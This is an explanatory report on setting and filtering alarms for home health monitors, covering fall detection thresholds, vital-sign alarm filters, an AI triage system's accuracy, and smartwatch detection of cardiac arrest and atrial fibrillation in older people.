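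*Older patients presenting with a fall and long lie* examined the records of 370 people over 80 who came to an emergency department after a fall and long lie without other trauma. It found no strong correlation between time on the floor and creatine kinase, a substance that damaged muscle releases into the blood. If the wait for help caused most of the harm, people who waited longer should have been harmed more. Only 4% had a warning of acute kidney injury, and a quarter went home the same day. However, a third of the patients had no creatine kinase test on record, and the test does not measure the effects of cold, fear or pressure sores.

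Good physical evidence shows that lying still can do harm. In *Rhabdomyolysis in older adults*, a study of 343 hospital patients with serious muscle breakdown, prolonged immobility was the most common cause, accounting for 65% of cases. The study does not show how often a long lie leads to muscle breakdown. *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall* reports that most people who cannot get up have only trivial injuries, yet doctors often diagnose dehydration, hypothermia, skin damage or infections such as pneumonia. Injury cannot explain those complications, although an infection may have come first and caused the fall.

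The evidence on death is weaker still. *Exploring the impact of experiencing a long lie fall*, a 2022 review, found only four eligible studies of what follows a long lie. The English protocol calls the link with mortality inconclusive because the studies are small and define a long lie differently. *Falls in Older Adults Requiring Emergency Services* found high mortality among 3,159 older people in the year after an ambulance took them to hospital following a fall. A high death rate after long lies would therefore not prove that the wait caused the deaths, because a bad fall is itself a warning sign.

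The English study should give a better answer. It covers about 115,000 ambulance calls, an estimated 16,000 of them with a documented long lie, and aims to find how long a person can lie on the floor before the wait becomes harmful. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Impact of having a long lie after a fall* (2025), still listed it as ongoing in May 2026. For now, it is reasonable to assume that delay causes some of the harm and that many hours on the floor are dangerous, but nobody has shown that the danger begins at one hour.

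### When an alarm is worth raising

The cost ratio, c, is the number of false alarms that someone judges to be as bad as one missed event. Suppose the probability of a fall, given the latest sensor readings, is p, and count the harm of one false alarm as 1.

- If the monitor raises an alarm, it will be false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p.
- If the monitor stays silent, it will miss a fall with probability p, so the expected cost is p × c.

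An alarm is the better choice when p × c is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to

p > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If missing a fall is twice as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should sound when a fall is more than 33% likely. If it is 10 times as bad, the cut-off is 9%, and if it is 100 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%.

People often overestimate c by picturing the worst kind of fall. Suppose a family would accept 100 false alarms to prevent one long lie. If 15% of falls lead to a long lie, as in the Cambridge study, a missed fall is as bad for them as 15 false alarms. So c is 15, and the monitor should sound when the chance of a fall is above about 6%.

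The same reasoning shows whether a monitor is worth using at all. If a missed fall is as bad as c false alarms, the total harm without a monitor is c for every fall, and the total with one is c for every missed fall plus 1 for every false alarm. The monitor is therefore worth using only if c is greater than the number of false alarms per fall caught. For someone who falls once a year, a family that considers a missed fall 15 times as bad as a false alarm would accept the second version of the AIDE-MOI sensor, at 11 false alarms per fall, and reject the sensor from the 15,500-hour study, at about 540.

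The rule assumes that every false alarm is equally bad and that a true alarm brings help in time. If responders slow down after many false alarms, each new one does more harm than the last.

It also needs a true probability, which a detector's score usually is not. Developers often give falls extra weight in training because the recordings contain so few. In *MicroNAS* (Mohasel, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), falls made up 1.7% of the laboratory data, and the formula gives each fall 58 times the weight of an ordinary movement. With that weighting, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1.7% in the laboratory, and far less in a home, where falls are rarer.

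A maker therefore cannot simply set the threshold to 1 ÷ (1 + c), where c is the number of false alarms considered as bad as one missed fall. The costream team, Aderinola and colleagues, instead tried 100 thresholds and kept the one with the lowest total of false alarms plus c times missed falls. For QUANT, the best-performing method, this gave a threshold of 0.36 when c was 2, close to the formula's 0.33. When c was 10, it gave 0.19, about twice the formula's 0.09.

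### Who should set the cost ratio

An older person may set c quite low. Fleming and Brayne quote a woman who was wearing her call alarm when she fell but did not press it because she feared being taken into hospital. Another participant refused to have an alarm because, according to her daughter, she thought it would keep going off by mistake. For people like them, a false alarm may mean strangers in the house or an unwanted trip to hospital. Someone who has spent a night on the floor, as one participant did, may accept more false alarms.

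How many false alarms a relative will accept depends partly on who answers them. Scheurer and colleagues judged 0.17 false alarms a week, or about one every six weeks, acceptable in a care home, where staff can check in moments. They considered the same rate too high for private homes, because a family member might have to travel a long way each time. If a monitoring centre takes the calls instead, a worried son or daughter might well prefer a more sensitive setting.

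A monitoring centre has to consider all its clients together, because staff dealing with a false alarm cannot answer another client. Emergency services have the same concern. Germany's Björn Steiger Foundation has warned that false calls from smartwatch fall detection tie up resources that may be needed elsewhere, according to heise online's *Google Pixel Watch 3 detects cardiac arrest and alerts rescuers*.

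The older person is the best person to ask first how many false alarms are acceptable, since they have to wait on the floor if the monitor misses a fall and are interrupted when it raises a false alarm. The people who respond can then set a limit on how many alarms they can answer.

### Why a threshold from test recordings can fail at home

The costream results show that the right threshold depends strongly on how often people fall. The table gives QUANT's results at four cost ratios. The last column compares each row with the one above.

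| Cost ratio | Sensitivity | False alarms per hour | Extra false alarms per extra fall caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4% | 0.48 | – |
| 2 | 84.3% | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 1.09 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 1.68 | 12 |

Each increase in the cost ratio adds more false alarms per extra fall caught than the last. Raising the ratio from 5 to 10 lowers the alarm threshold, which adds 0.59 false alarms an hour and raises sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points. With a fall in every 20-minute recording, that means catching 0.048 more falls an hour, or about 12 extra false alarms per extra fall caught. At a cost ratio of 10, this number should not exceed 10, but the published figures are averages over several training runs and do not fit together exactly.

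Twelve false alarms for each fall caught might be acceptable. But if someone who falls once a year wore the same detector around the clock, the lower threshold would add more than 5,000 false alarms a year and catch an extra 0.016 falls a year, or about one every 63 years. That is over 320,000 more false alarms for each extra fall caught.

Ordinary days, and especially nights, would probably produce fewer false alarms than these recordings. Even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, there would still be more than 3,000 false alarms for each extra fall caught.

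Bayes' rule explains the gap. It multiplies the odds of a fall before the sensor reading by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that reading is during falls than during ordinary movement, to give the odds after the reading. If a detector makes one decision a minute, the starting odds are 19 to 1 against a fall in the costream recordings, where one minute in 20 contains a fall. For a person who falls once a year, they are about 525,600 to 1 against. If missing a fall is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile once the odds are better than 10 to 1 against. The likelihood ratio must therefore exceed 1.9 in the recordings, but about 52,600 at home.

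Developers should therefore choose thresholds using the rates of falls and false alarms in ordinary life. The best threshold is the one that gives the lowest daily cost:

f + c × r × (1 − s)

Here f and s change with the threshold, and r is the real rate of falls among the people who will use the monitor. At the published rates and a cost ratio of 10, no setting of QUANT would suit the person in our example, who falls once a year. Even the standard threshold of 0.5 would produce about 4,100 false alarms for each fall caught, so the family would do better to leave it off.

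### A watch that misses a third of emergencies by design

Google made a very different trade-off for cardiac arrest. Its Pixel Watch can call the emergency services when it detects a loss of pulse. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes three successive checks. The watch first looks for a sudden drop in the pulse signal while the arm is still. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped. Finally, the watch uses extra lights and sensor settings to search for a weak pulse. If it still finds none, it asks the wearer to respond and calls for help after 35 seconds without an answer. Each check prevents some false calls but adds another chance of missing a real arrest.

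Google's instructions for use, *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), give a sensitivity of 69.3% in a study of 135 people, or 64.5% after adjusting for the watch's performance following a simulated collapse. The watch made one false call in 7.75 user-years. Shah and Sunshine report one in more than 21 person-years across two studies. One false call is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even with 21 person-years of data, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every four years to one every 800.

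The sensitivity figure is also uncertain because the participants only simulated a loss of pulse. Much of the development data came from people wearing a tourniquet that stopped blood flow to the wrist, which produces a signal similar to that of a stopped heart. In January 2026, van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues published what they believe is the first detailed account of automated detection of a spontaneous arrest, in a person at the end of life (*First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*). One case is not enough to estimate how many arrests a watch would miss.

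It makes sense to accept so many misses because cardiac arrest is extremely rare among the intended users. Shah and Sunshine estimate that recording hundreds of arrests would take millions of person-years. Suppose that means one arrest in 10,000 years of wear. With a sensitivity of 65%, the watch would make roughly 730 false calls for every arrest it detected at the lower false-call rate, and about 2,000 at the higher one. If it made one false call a month, it would make at least 120,000 for every arrest it detected, even if it missed none.

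The benefit of a true call could be large. In the Seattle area, 20% of people survive a witnessed cardiac arrest and 4% survive an unwitnessed one. At those rates, turning six unwitnessed arrests into witnessed ones would save about one life and come with some 4,500 to 12,000 false calls. This estimate is optimistic because a watch, unlike a bystander, cannot start chest compressions.

If the watch misses a cardiac arrest, the wearer is no worse off than without it, unless they were relying on it. Google warns that the absence of an alert does not mean that nothing has happened. The feature is unsuitable for many of the older people who might want it most. It is not intended for people with a known high risk of sudden cardiac death, including those with coronary artery disease, and Google has not tested it in people with cognitive impairment.

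A wearer can easily tolerate one false emergency call every 8 to 21 years, but a million wearers would produce about 48,000 to 129,000 of them a year.

### Setting an alarm budget first

A service that struggles to agree on a cost ratio can start with an alarm budget, the most false alarms that its responders can handle properly. It then chooses the threshold to fit:

1. Decide who will answer the alarms and how many false ones they can handle each day.
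2. Divide that number by the number of people monitored.
3. Run the detector on free-living data from similar people, and find the lowest threshold that stays within the budget.
4. Measure sensitivity to real falls at that threshold. If it is too low, look for a better detector instead of stretching the budget.

If a monitoring centre with 1,000 clients can handle 20 false alarms a day, its limit is 0.02 per client per day, or one per client every 50 days. The second version of the AIDE-MOI sensor would slightly exceed this limit, with about 24 false alarms a day across all clients, while the sensor from the 15,500-hour study would raise nearly 1,200 a day.

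Households will also tolerate only so many interruptions. Junca and Junca argue that people will switch off a monitor that interrupts them twice a day. This sounds plausible, but most families would probably want far fewer interruptions.

Scheurer and colleagues set their thresholds just wide enough to include every fall in the training data and accepted however many false alarms resulted. This worked fairly well in a care home, but the sensor still missed 4 of the next 20 falls.

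A false-alarm budget also makes it easier to compare detectors. In the costream tests, QUANT and Catch22 both caught about 88 to 89% of falls at a cost ratio of 10, but Catch22 raised 3.60 false alarms an hour and QUANT raised 1.68. The methods differed most below one false alarm an hour, and any household would need a rate well below that. Another method, MiniRocket, produced only yes-or-no outputs in its standard form, so moving the threshold had no effect. A buyer should ask whether the threshold can be changed and who can change it.

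Giving every client the same score threshold uses much of the false-alarm budget on people who rarely fall. It is better to send an alert at the same probability of a fall for everyone, which means setting a lower score threshold for people who fall often. The centre could allow one false alarm a fortnight for each of its 100 most frequent fallers and one every three months for each of the other 900. That would total about 17 false alarms a day, which is within the budget.

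Asking people about past falls can help identify frequent fallers. In the Cambridge study, half of the people who fell during the year had recalled two or more falls in the previous year, compared with 9% of those who did not fall.

### When to fit a threshold to one person

The number of false alarms varies widely from person to person, and some people wearing the AIDE-MOI sensor had none. Scheurer and colleagues suggest training the software on each wearer's own movements. If someone always drops heavily into a chair, for example, the monitor could learn to ignore that movement without becoming less sensitive for everyone else.

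Adjusting the alarm threshold to each wearer is risky because a home produces many false alarms to learn from and very few falls. If the software raises the threshold each time the wearer cancels an alarm, the false alarms will stop, but nobody will know how many falls it would now miss. The maker should cap the threshold and test each personal setting on recordings of other people's real falls before accepting it.

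Personal thresholds can also miss a slow decline. A monitor might raise an alarm when someone's walking speed drops 10% below their average for the past four weeks. If the person slows by 1% a week, the average falls too, and their speed is never more than about 3% below it. After six months they would have lost nearly a quarter of their speed without triggering an alarm.

The monitor can avoid this by also comparing each week with a fixed baseline, such as the person's first month of use. In this example, that comparison would raise an alarm after about 11 weeks. A nurse or relative should look into why the pace changed before anyone resets the baseline. A slower pace may be normal after a hip operation, but it could be the first sign of an illness that needs treatment.

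## Filtering alarms before they reach a person

A service that exceeds its alarm budget can filter alarms instead of raising its threshold. Software checks each alarm against other information and can then drop it, delay it or merge it with another. Filters matter most for monitors of vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen, which take readings all day. Climbing the stairs or sleeping deeply can push these readings outside the normal range in someone who isn't ill. Filters therefore have to remove non-actionable alarms as well as false ones, but any filter can also remove a real warning.

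### Removing bad readings

An artefact is a reading caused by a problem with the sensor rather than a change in the body. For example, a loose finger clip can show a sudden drop in blood oxygen. Software can discard readings taken while the person is moving a lot or the signal is weak. It can then smooth the rest with a running median, which replaces each reading with the middle value of the last few minutes. If five readings in a row are 96%, 95%, 71%, 96% and 95%, the median is 95%, so the 71% is removed even if it was a real drop that lasted for one reading.

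Zahradka, Geoghan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms in a Real-World Healthcare*, tried different alarm settings on 12,869 hours of recordings from 76 patients receiving hospital-level care at home. Taking the median reading over four hours instead of five minutes cut the number of four-hour periods with a low-oxygen alarm by 71%.

Requiring two abnormal signs at once also reduced alarms. One patient's oxygen level hovered around 93%. With a one-hour median, a rule based on oxygen alone raised 2.3 alarms a day, while a rule that required both low oxygen and fast breathing raised 0.2. The recordings did not include what later happened to the patients, so the study cannot show how many of the removed alarms mattered.

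### Waiting for a deviation to last

The next filter delays the alarm and raises it only if the reading stays abnormal for a set time. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites hospital studies in which such delays cut false alarms by 25–67%.

Delaying alarms can also cause real events to be missed. Van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring*, tested different alarm rules on recordings from 39 surgical patients on an Amsterdam hospital ward. The patients had 18 complications, such as pneumonia, while wearing a chest patch. The original rule required an abnormal reading to last 14 minutes. Extending this to 24 minutes cut alarms from 0.49 to 0.25 per patient per day, but the number of complications with a related alarm fell from 11 to 9.

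A better rule combines duration with size, so that a large deviation raises an alarm sooner than a small one. Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*, used rules of this kind in Copenhagen. Their oxygen alarm sounds after:

- 60 minutes at 92% or below
- 10 minutes at 88% or below
- 5 minutes at 85% or below
- 1 minute at 80% or below

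The heart rate alarm goes off only after an hour at 111 beats a minute or more, or half an hour above 130. A heart rate of 150 that lasts 25 minutes therefore raises no alarm. That is reasonable if the person has been gardening, but the delay could be dangerous if their heart has gone into an abnormal rhythm while they are sitting still.

### Comparing readings with the person's own normal

Someone with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, may usually have a blood oxygen level that would be alarming in most other people. Adaptive filters replace the standard alarm limits with limits based on the person's own earlier readings.

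Van Rossum and colleagues set each patient's limits so that 1% of the first day's readings fell below them and 1% fell above. These limits detected 14 of the 18 complications, compared with 11 under the original rule, but raised 1.81 alarms per patient per day, nearly four times as many. Some of the extra detections may be due to chance, since a monitor that sounds more often is more likely to sound shortly before a complication. The limits also make many alarms inevitable, because 2% of readings would fall outside them even if the patient's condition never changed.

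This study's results give little support to the claim that adaptive limits, including personal ones, can reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity, although Sigvardt and colleagues cite it as showing this. The only single change that reduced alarms without missing any complications was lowering the lower limits at night, when heart rate and breathing naturally slow, and it cut alarms only from 0.49 to 0.45 a day.

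A monitor that learns its limits while someone is ill may treat the illness as normal. The first day after an operation and the first day home from hospital are therefore poor baselines.

### Merging repeats

A fever that lasts all day should not produce a new alarm every two minutes. The Copenhagen rules repeat an alarm after ten minutes if the problem continues. The Amsterdam patch does not repeat an alarm until the reading has been normal for at least ten minutes.

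A service that can respond more slowly can merge many more alarms. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency in Remote Patient Monitoring Programs* (Van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) describes a blood pressure programme in Rotterdam in which 174 people took their own readings at home. Nurses handled each person's alarms from the same day together, which turned 3,646 alarms into 2,101 tasks over a year. Weekend alarms waited until Monday, which may be acceptable for adjusting blood pressure tablets but not for a sudden drop in oxygen.

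Merging alarms is dangerous when the software treats a worsening problem as a repeat. If a nurse has already dealt with an alarm for an oxygen level of 91%, a fall to 84% an hour later should still raise a new alarm.

### From 74 alarms a day to 5

The Copenhagen study, part of the WARD-HOME project, shows most clearly what these filters do in real homes. Sigvardt and colleagues monitored 98 adults who had just left hospital after an acute illness. Their average age was 66, and about half had COPD. They wore up to three devices: a chest patch for heart rate and breathing, a wrist-worn oxygen sensor and a cuff that measured blood pressure every hour. The team collected 8,372 hours of data, a median of 71 hours per patient, and processed the same recordings in three ways.

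| Filters | Median alarms per patient per day | Range for the middle half of patients |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 74 | 36–125 |
| **Artefact removal** | 67 | 33–103 |
| **Artefact removal plus size and duration rules** | 5 | 1–13 |

Removing artefacts made little difference, and for some oxygen limits it increased the number of alarms. Alarms for levels of 88% or below rose from an average of 7.8 to 9.1 per patient per day, perhaps because noise had hidden some drops before the signal was cleaned. Most of the reduction in alarms came from ignoring readings that may well have been correct but were too brief or too mild to meet the new rules.

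The paper reports an overall reduction of 84%, although the median fell by 93%. The figures probably differ because the 84% comes from averages, which a few patients with very many alarms can raise.

Other services may get different results. The researchers phoned or visited every day to check that the devices were on properly, which probably reduced artefacts. They also excluded people who could not give consent or get to the front door, so the results may not apply to the frailest people living alone.

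### What the filters may have removed

Three of the 98 patients had a serious medical event during monitoring or within a day after it ended. Without filters, they had 17, 22 and 34 alarms in the 24 hours before the event. With all the filters on, the first patient would have had no alarms in that time, and the other two would have had 3 and 8.

Together, the three patients' alarms fell from 73 to 11, or by 85%. This is close to the overall reduction, so there is no sign that the filters were more likely to keep alarms that came before a serious event.

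It is also unclear whether the original alarms were useful warnings. In the 24 hours before their event, all three patients had fewer unfiltered alarms than the typical patient had on an ordinary day, although they may have been monitored for only part of that time. Sigvardt and colleagues state that the study cannot show whether the filters preserved the signs of real deterioration. The filters removed all the alarms before one of the three events, which is compatible with a true loss rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

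A study that could settle the question would work like this:

1. Fix the filter rules before collecting any data.
2. Monitor people like the intended users and save every unfiltered reading. Staff keep responding to the existing alarms while the new filter runs silently in the background.
3. Ask clinicians who cannot see the alarms to identify each serious event and when it began.
4. For each event, check whether at least one relevant alarm came early enough to act on, both with and without the filter. Count events, since losing 30 repeats of one warning does no harm if the first gets through.
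5. Run the same check on ordinary days, to find out how often an alarm would have preceded an event by chance.

The study would have to be large. If a filter lost none of 60 events, its true loss rate would probably be below 5%, by the rule of three. At the rate of serious events in the Copenhagen study, collecting 60 would take about 2,000 patients. Such events are uncommon even in hospital, where patients are sicker. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration, and Clinical Actions* followed 1,529 continuously monitored patients, of whom only 68 died or needed emergency surgery or intensive care. Of those 68, 56 had good enough recordings from their last three days.

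### Sixty thousand alarms in Valladolid

A filter can look impressive when there are no emergencies to miss, as a Spanish trial shows. Alcoceba-Herrero, Coco-Martín and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial to Assess the Feasibility of a Novel Clinical Decision Support System*, studied people isolating at home with COVID-19 in the winter of 2021–22. A smartwatch and a finger clip monitored 103 of them and produced 60,618 alarms.

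Software resolved 57,657 of these (95%) without alerting any staff. It dismissed alarms caused by faulty measurement and sent patients questions through an app, such as whether they were exercising. That left 2,961 alarms for staff, about 29 per patient. Of these, 405 were severe. A severe alarm went to the emergency service only if the patient confirmed it, which happened five times. The service phoned all five patients and decided that none needed further care. Primary care staff checked the other 400 severe alarms on screen and phoned the patient in about two-thirds of cases.

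The trial, which used real data, shows that a filter can keep large numbers of alarms from reaching clinicians. It does not show that the filter is safe, because no patient in either group developed pneumonia, went into hospital or died. A filter that deleted every alarm would have had the same clinical results. Only five of the monitored patients were over 65, and the trial excluded anyone with cognitive impairment or without the skills to use the app.

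The share of alarms that software handles automatically is also a poor measure of how well the software recognises illness. In the Rotterdam blood pressure programme, software handled 79% of alarms, but most of those were notices that someone had missed a scheduled reading.

### AI as a second judge

Fixed rules don't account for a new prescription or last week's hospital stay. A language model can interpret a reading in light of the person's records, much as Gemini reviews thermal clips in the fall detector that Junca and Junca tested.

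*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, a system the team built to filter alarms for AnsibleHealth, the monitoring company where they work. Sentinel uses Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which can search a patient's diagnoses, medicines, past readings and clinical notes before placing each reading in one of four groups: contact the patient within an hour, contact them within a day, review within two weeks, or do nothing.

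The team tested Sentinel on 500 real home readings from blood pressure cuffs, finger clips and scales, taken from 340 patients with an average age of 70. Three clinicians judged each reading, and the researchers excluded 33 with tied votes. Sentinel identified 23 of the 24 readings that the majority called emergencies. It flagged 92 of the 104 readings that needed contact within a day, a group that includes the emergencies. It also wrongly flagged 52 of the 363 that could wait. About 64% of its alarms were therefore right by the clinicians' standard, a far higher share than for most of the fall detectors described earlier.

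That standard is not very firm, however, because individual clinicians recognised only 60% of the emergencies when each was compared with the others. Sentinel's score of 23 out of 24 measures its agreement with the majority of clinicians, not whether those 24 patients became seriously ill. Two doctors later reviewed the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels more urgent than the majority had, and after discussion they agreed with Sentinel's rating every time. Readings rated too low matter more for safety, and Sentinel rated 12 of the 104 that needed prompt contact too low.

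Sentinel sometimes rates the same reading differently from one run to the next. When the team ran 100 readings through it five times each, 17 received different ratings. A service could run borderline readings several times and act on the most urgent rating, though this would raise more alarms. At a median cost of $0.34 and about a minute and a half per reading, repeat runs would be practical for a few readings a day, but not for a sensor that produces one every minute.

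*Veritas-RPM* uses six specialist modules to look for particular causes of false alarms, such as a loose sensor or exercise. Misro, Sharma and Gowda (2026) tested it on 98 synthetic cases, and it correctly suppressed 82. But every case was a false alarm, so a program that suppressed everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore doesn't show whether the system would also suppress real emergencies.

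The system's rules could cause it to miss emergencies. In one example, it accepts an oxygen level of 86% or above in a patient with COPD. In the Copenhagen study, a level of 88% for ten minutes raised an alarm, even though half the patients had COPD. The developers plan to test the system next on 200 real cases, but their listed success criteria cover unnecessary alarms and speed, not missed emergencies.

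Another approach is to flag anything unusual, without specifying in advance what an emergency looks like. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012, put online again in 2026) applied this to doctors' orders for medicines and tests, using the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients. Their software estimates how likely an order is given the patient's condition, and raises an alarm if the order is very unlikely and still looks unlikely the next day. Experts judged between 25% and 66% of the alarms useful, with the highest share among the most unusual orders. The study covered hospital orders, so it does not show that the method can recognise illness from readings taken at home.

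A filter does less harm if it ranks alarms instead of deleting them. Fernandes and colleagues attach to each alarm an estimate of how likely it is to be false, based on signs such as a low battery, old electrodes or recent movement. They tested this only in a simulated intensive care unit with four patients, and gave each sign equal weight without checking how well it predicted false alarms. Keeping every alarm visible is still sensible, because staff can overrule a poor estimate only if they can see the alarm.

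### Asking the person

The last filter is to ask the person whether they need help. Systems differ in how they treat a lack of response. In Valladolid, severe alarms went to the emergency service only if the patient confirmed them, so an unconscious patient had to rely on primary care staff to notice. The Apple Watch places a call if the wearer doesn't respond during the countdown. For emergencies that can make someone unable to respond, a system should call for help when it gets no answer.

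The four-legged robot in *From Companion to Guardian*, a prototype from November 2026, follows the same principle but shortens its usual 60-second wait for an answer if it detects further signs of trouble. If the person's eyes close after a suspected fall, it waits only 40 seconds from that point, and if it detects them lying down, only 20. If the person is lying down with closed eyes but hasn't fallen, it still waits the full 60 seconds, since they may be asleep. The timing worked as planned in 25 staged trials, but one researcher performed them all, so the trials don't show how an older person would respond.

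**A sleeping person may not answer.** Silence is therefore much weaker evidence of an emergency at night than during the day. Suppose that 5% of alarms are real and that 95% of people in a real emergency do not answer. If only 2% of people who are awake and well fail to answer, silence raises the chance of an emergency from 5% to 71%. If 80% of people who are asleep and well fail to answer, it raises the chance only to about 6%. At night, a monitor should therefore repeat the question more loudly, then call a relative or a monitoring centre before it sends an ambulance. The robot's designers also suggest repeating the question, and taking into account the time of day and whether the person is on a bed or sofa.

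**A confused person may say they are fine.** Suppose a monitor detects 80% of falls but cancels the alarm if the person says they are okay. If half the people with dementia who fall say this, its sensitivity for them drops to 40%. People who are not confused may also say they are fine because they fear going into hospital, which is why the woman in the Cambridge study did not press her alarm.

The robot's design makes this worse because when someone says "okay", it deletes the record of the fall and ignores that they are lying down until they get up. If a woman fell, said she was fine and then could not stand, the robot would not check on her again unless she fell again, closed her eyes for at least five seconds, asked for help or said something it recognised as distress. The Apple Watch also lets the wearer cancel the alarm, but it records the fall in the Health app unless the wearer replies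 that they did not fall. A carer who knows to look there may find out later.

A safer design would check whether the person has got up, as the ceiling radar on trial in Beijing already does. If a person with dementia says "I'm fine", the monitor could wait a little longer but keep checking.

**A deaf person may not hear the question.** The robot also turns on a yellow light and raises its body slightly, but neither helps someone who is facing away or does not know what the signals mean. If the person doesn't respond, any false alarm could become an emergency call. The Apple Watch is better because it taps the wrist as well as making a sound. Many people take out their hearing aids at night, so anyone installing a monitor should also test at bedtime whether the person notices the question.

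## Judging warnings of heart trouble, infection and decline

Warnings of heart trouble, infection or general decline are harder to score than fall alarms, because these illnesses build up over days and have no clear start. The researcher has to decide how early a warning may come and still count as correct, and a long window flatters the monitor. If alarms come at random at a rate of a per day, the chance of at least one in the w days before a hospital admission is

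1 − e^(−a × w)

A monitor that sounded at random once a week would therefore "predict" 86% of admissions if any alarm in the previous fortnight counted.

The number of events found also depends on how hard anyone looks for them. An irregular heartbeat that comes and goes without symptoms is recorded only if someone happens to be measuring at the time. Early treatment may prevent the illness a warning predicted, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording warnings without showing them to anyone, but then nobody can act on the correct ones.

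### How a watch detects an irregular heartbeat

In atrial fibrillation (AF), the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting properly. Blood can pool there and clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, reduce the risk of stroke but make serious bleeding more likely.

A watch infers atrial fibrillation (AF) from the pulse. It shines light into the wrist, measures how much comes back as each beat pushes blood through the skin, and times the gaps between beats. Gaps of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.82 seconds look normal, while gaps of 0.62, 1.05, 0.71 and 0.94 seconds suggest AF. Extra heartbeats and arm movements can look similar, so the software requires repeated evidence. In the Apple Heart Study, the watch took one-minute recordings while the wearer was still, and sent a notification only if five of six consecutive recordings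 within 48 hours were irregular. The recordings were at least 15 minutes apart, so an episode shorter than an hour would rarely trigger a notification.

Apple's study enrolled 419,297 people with an average age of about 41, and 0.52% of them received a notification of an irregular pulse. *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation*, a July 2026 review, reports two figures for how often these notifications were right. An ECG patch, which records the heart's electrical signal, confirmed atrial fibrillation (AF) in 34% of the notified people who completed follow-up. When the watch flagged an irregular pulse while someone was wearing the patch, the patch showed AF 84% of the time. The 84% figure better measures how well the watch reads a pulse, because AF may stop before the patch arrives, but the 34% figure is closer to what a doctor would find by ordering a patch after a notification. The Fitbit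 Heart Study, with 455,699 people, reported 98.2% when comparing the device with a simultaneous ECG.

None of these percentages measures how many cases the watches missed. Of the 293,015 participants in Apple's study who received no notification and completed the final survey, 3,070 reported a new diagnosis of AF, according to MedTech Dive. Even if all 2,161 people notified had AF, the watches would have flagged only about 41% of the 5,231 people with the condition. This is a rough estimate, because people reported their own diagnoses and some may have developed AF after they stopped wearing the watch. The confirmation rate is also uncertain, because only 450 of the people notified returned a patch.

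Studies of older people often test smartwatches in easier conditions than home use. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2025 review, combined 26 studies with a typical age of 66.5, in which about 11% of patients had atrial fibrillation (AF). Some of these studies compared the watch with a hospital ECG, which tests whether the watch can recognise AF that is already happening. At home, the watch also has to be on the wrist and recording when an episode begins. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* concludes that the sensitivity of smartwatches in different populations is unknown.

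A better test compares the watch with a monitor implanted under the skin, which records the heartbeat continuously and so shows which episodes the watch missed. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) describes a pilot study of this kind, Find-AF 2 Watch, in people who had recently had a stroke. Both devices tested, the Apple Watch Series 10 and the PulseOn, were more likely to detect long episodes than short ones. When people charged their device less often, they wore it longer and it detected more of their atrial fibrillation. A sensitivity figure for a watch therefore means little unless it is reported with the length of the episodes and the hours of wear.

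### Trials in people over 65

The EQUAL trial, reported in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026), tested a complete service as well as a watch. It randomly assigned 437 Dutch patients aged 65 or over to six months with a watch or to standard care. Their median age was 75, and all had a raised risk of stroke but no known atrial fibrillation (AF).

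Patients in the watch group wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day. If it notified them of an irregular pulse or they felt symptoms, they touched it to record a 30-second ECG. Two cardiac nurses reviewed each recording within 24 hours and discussed suspicious ones with a cardiologist. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 21 of 219 people with a watch (9.6%) and 5 of 218 without one (2.3%), or one extra diagnosis for every 14 people given a watch.

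All five patients diagnosed with atrial fibrillation under standard care had symptoms, compared with nine of the 21 diagnosed in the watch group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026). The condition was probably about equally common in both groups, since the watches were assigned at random. Fewer cases were found under standard care because people without symptoms had little reason to have their heartbeat checked.

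Human review was also essential. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that 37 people had at least one watch ECG first labelled AF, but AF was confirmed in only 20 of them. The positive predictive value was therefore 54% per person, even after the notification and the ECG. A clinic that relied on the first label would have given anticoagulants to 17 people without confirmed AF.

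Cheaper checks can also find atrial fibrillation. *Evidence Gaps and Lessons in the Early Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (Martín-Luján, 2025) reports on 149 high-risk patients aged 65 to 85 who used a heart-rhythm app for 14 days. The app flagged 18 of them, and doctors later diagnosed 13 new cases in the whole group, so at most 72% of those flagged had a confirmed diagnosis.

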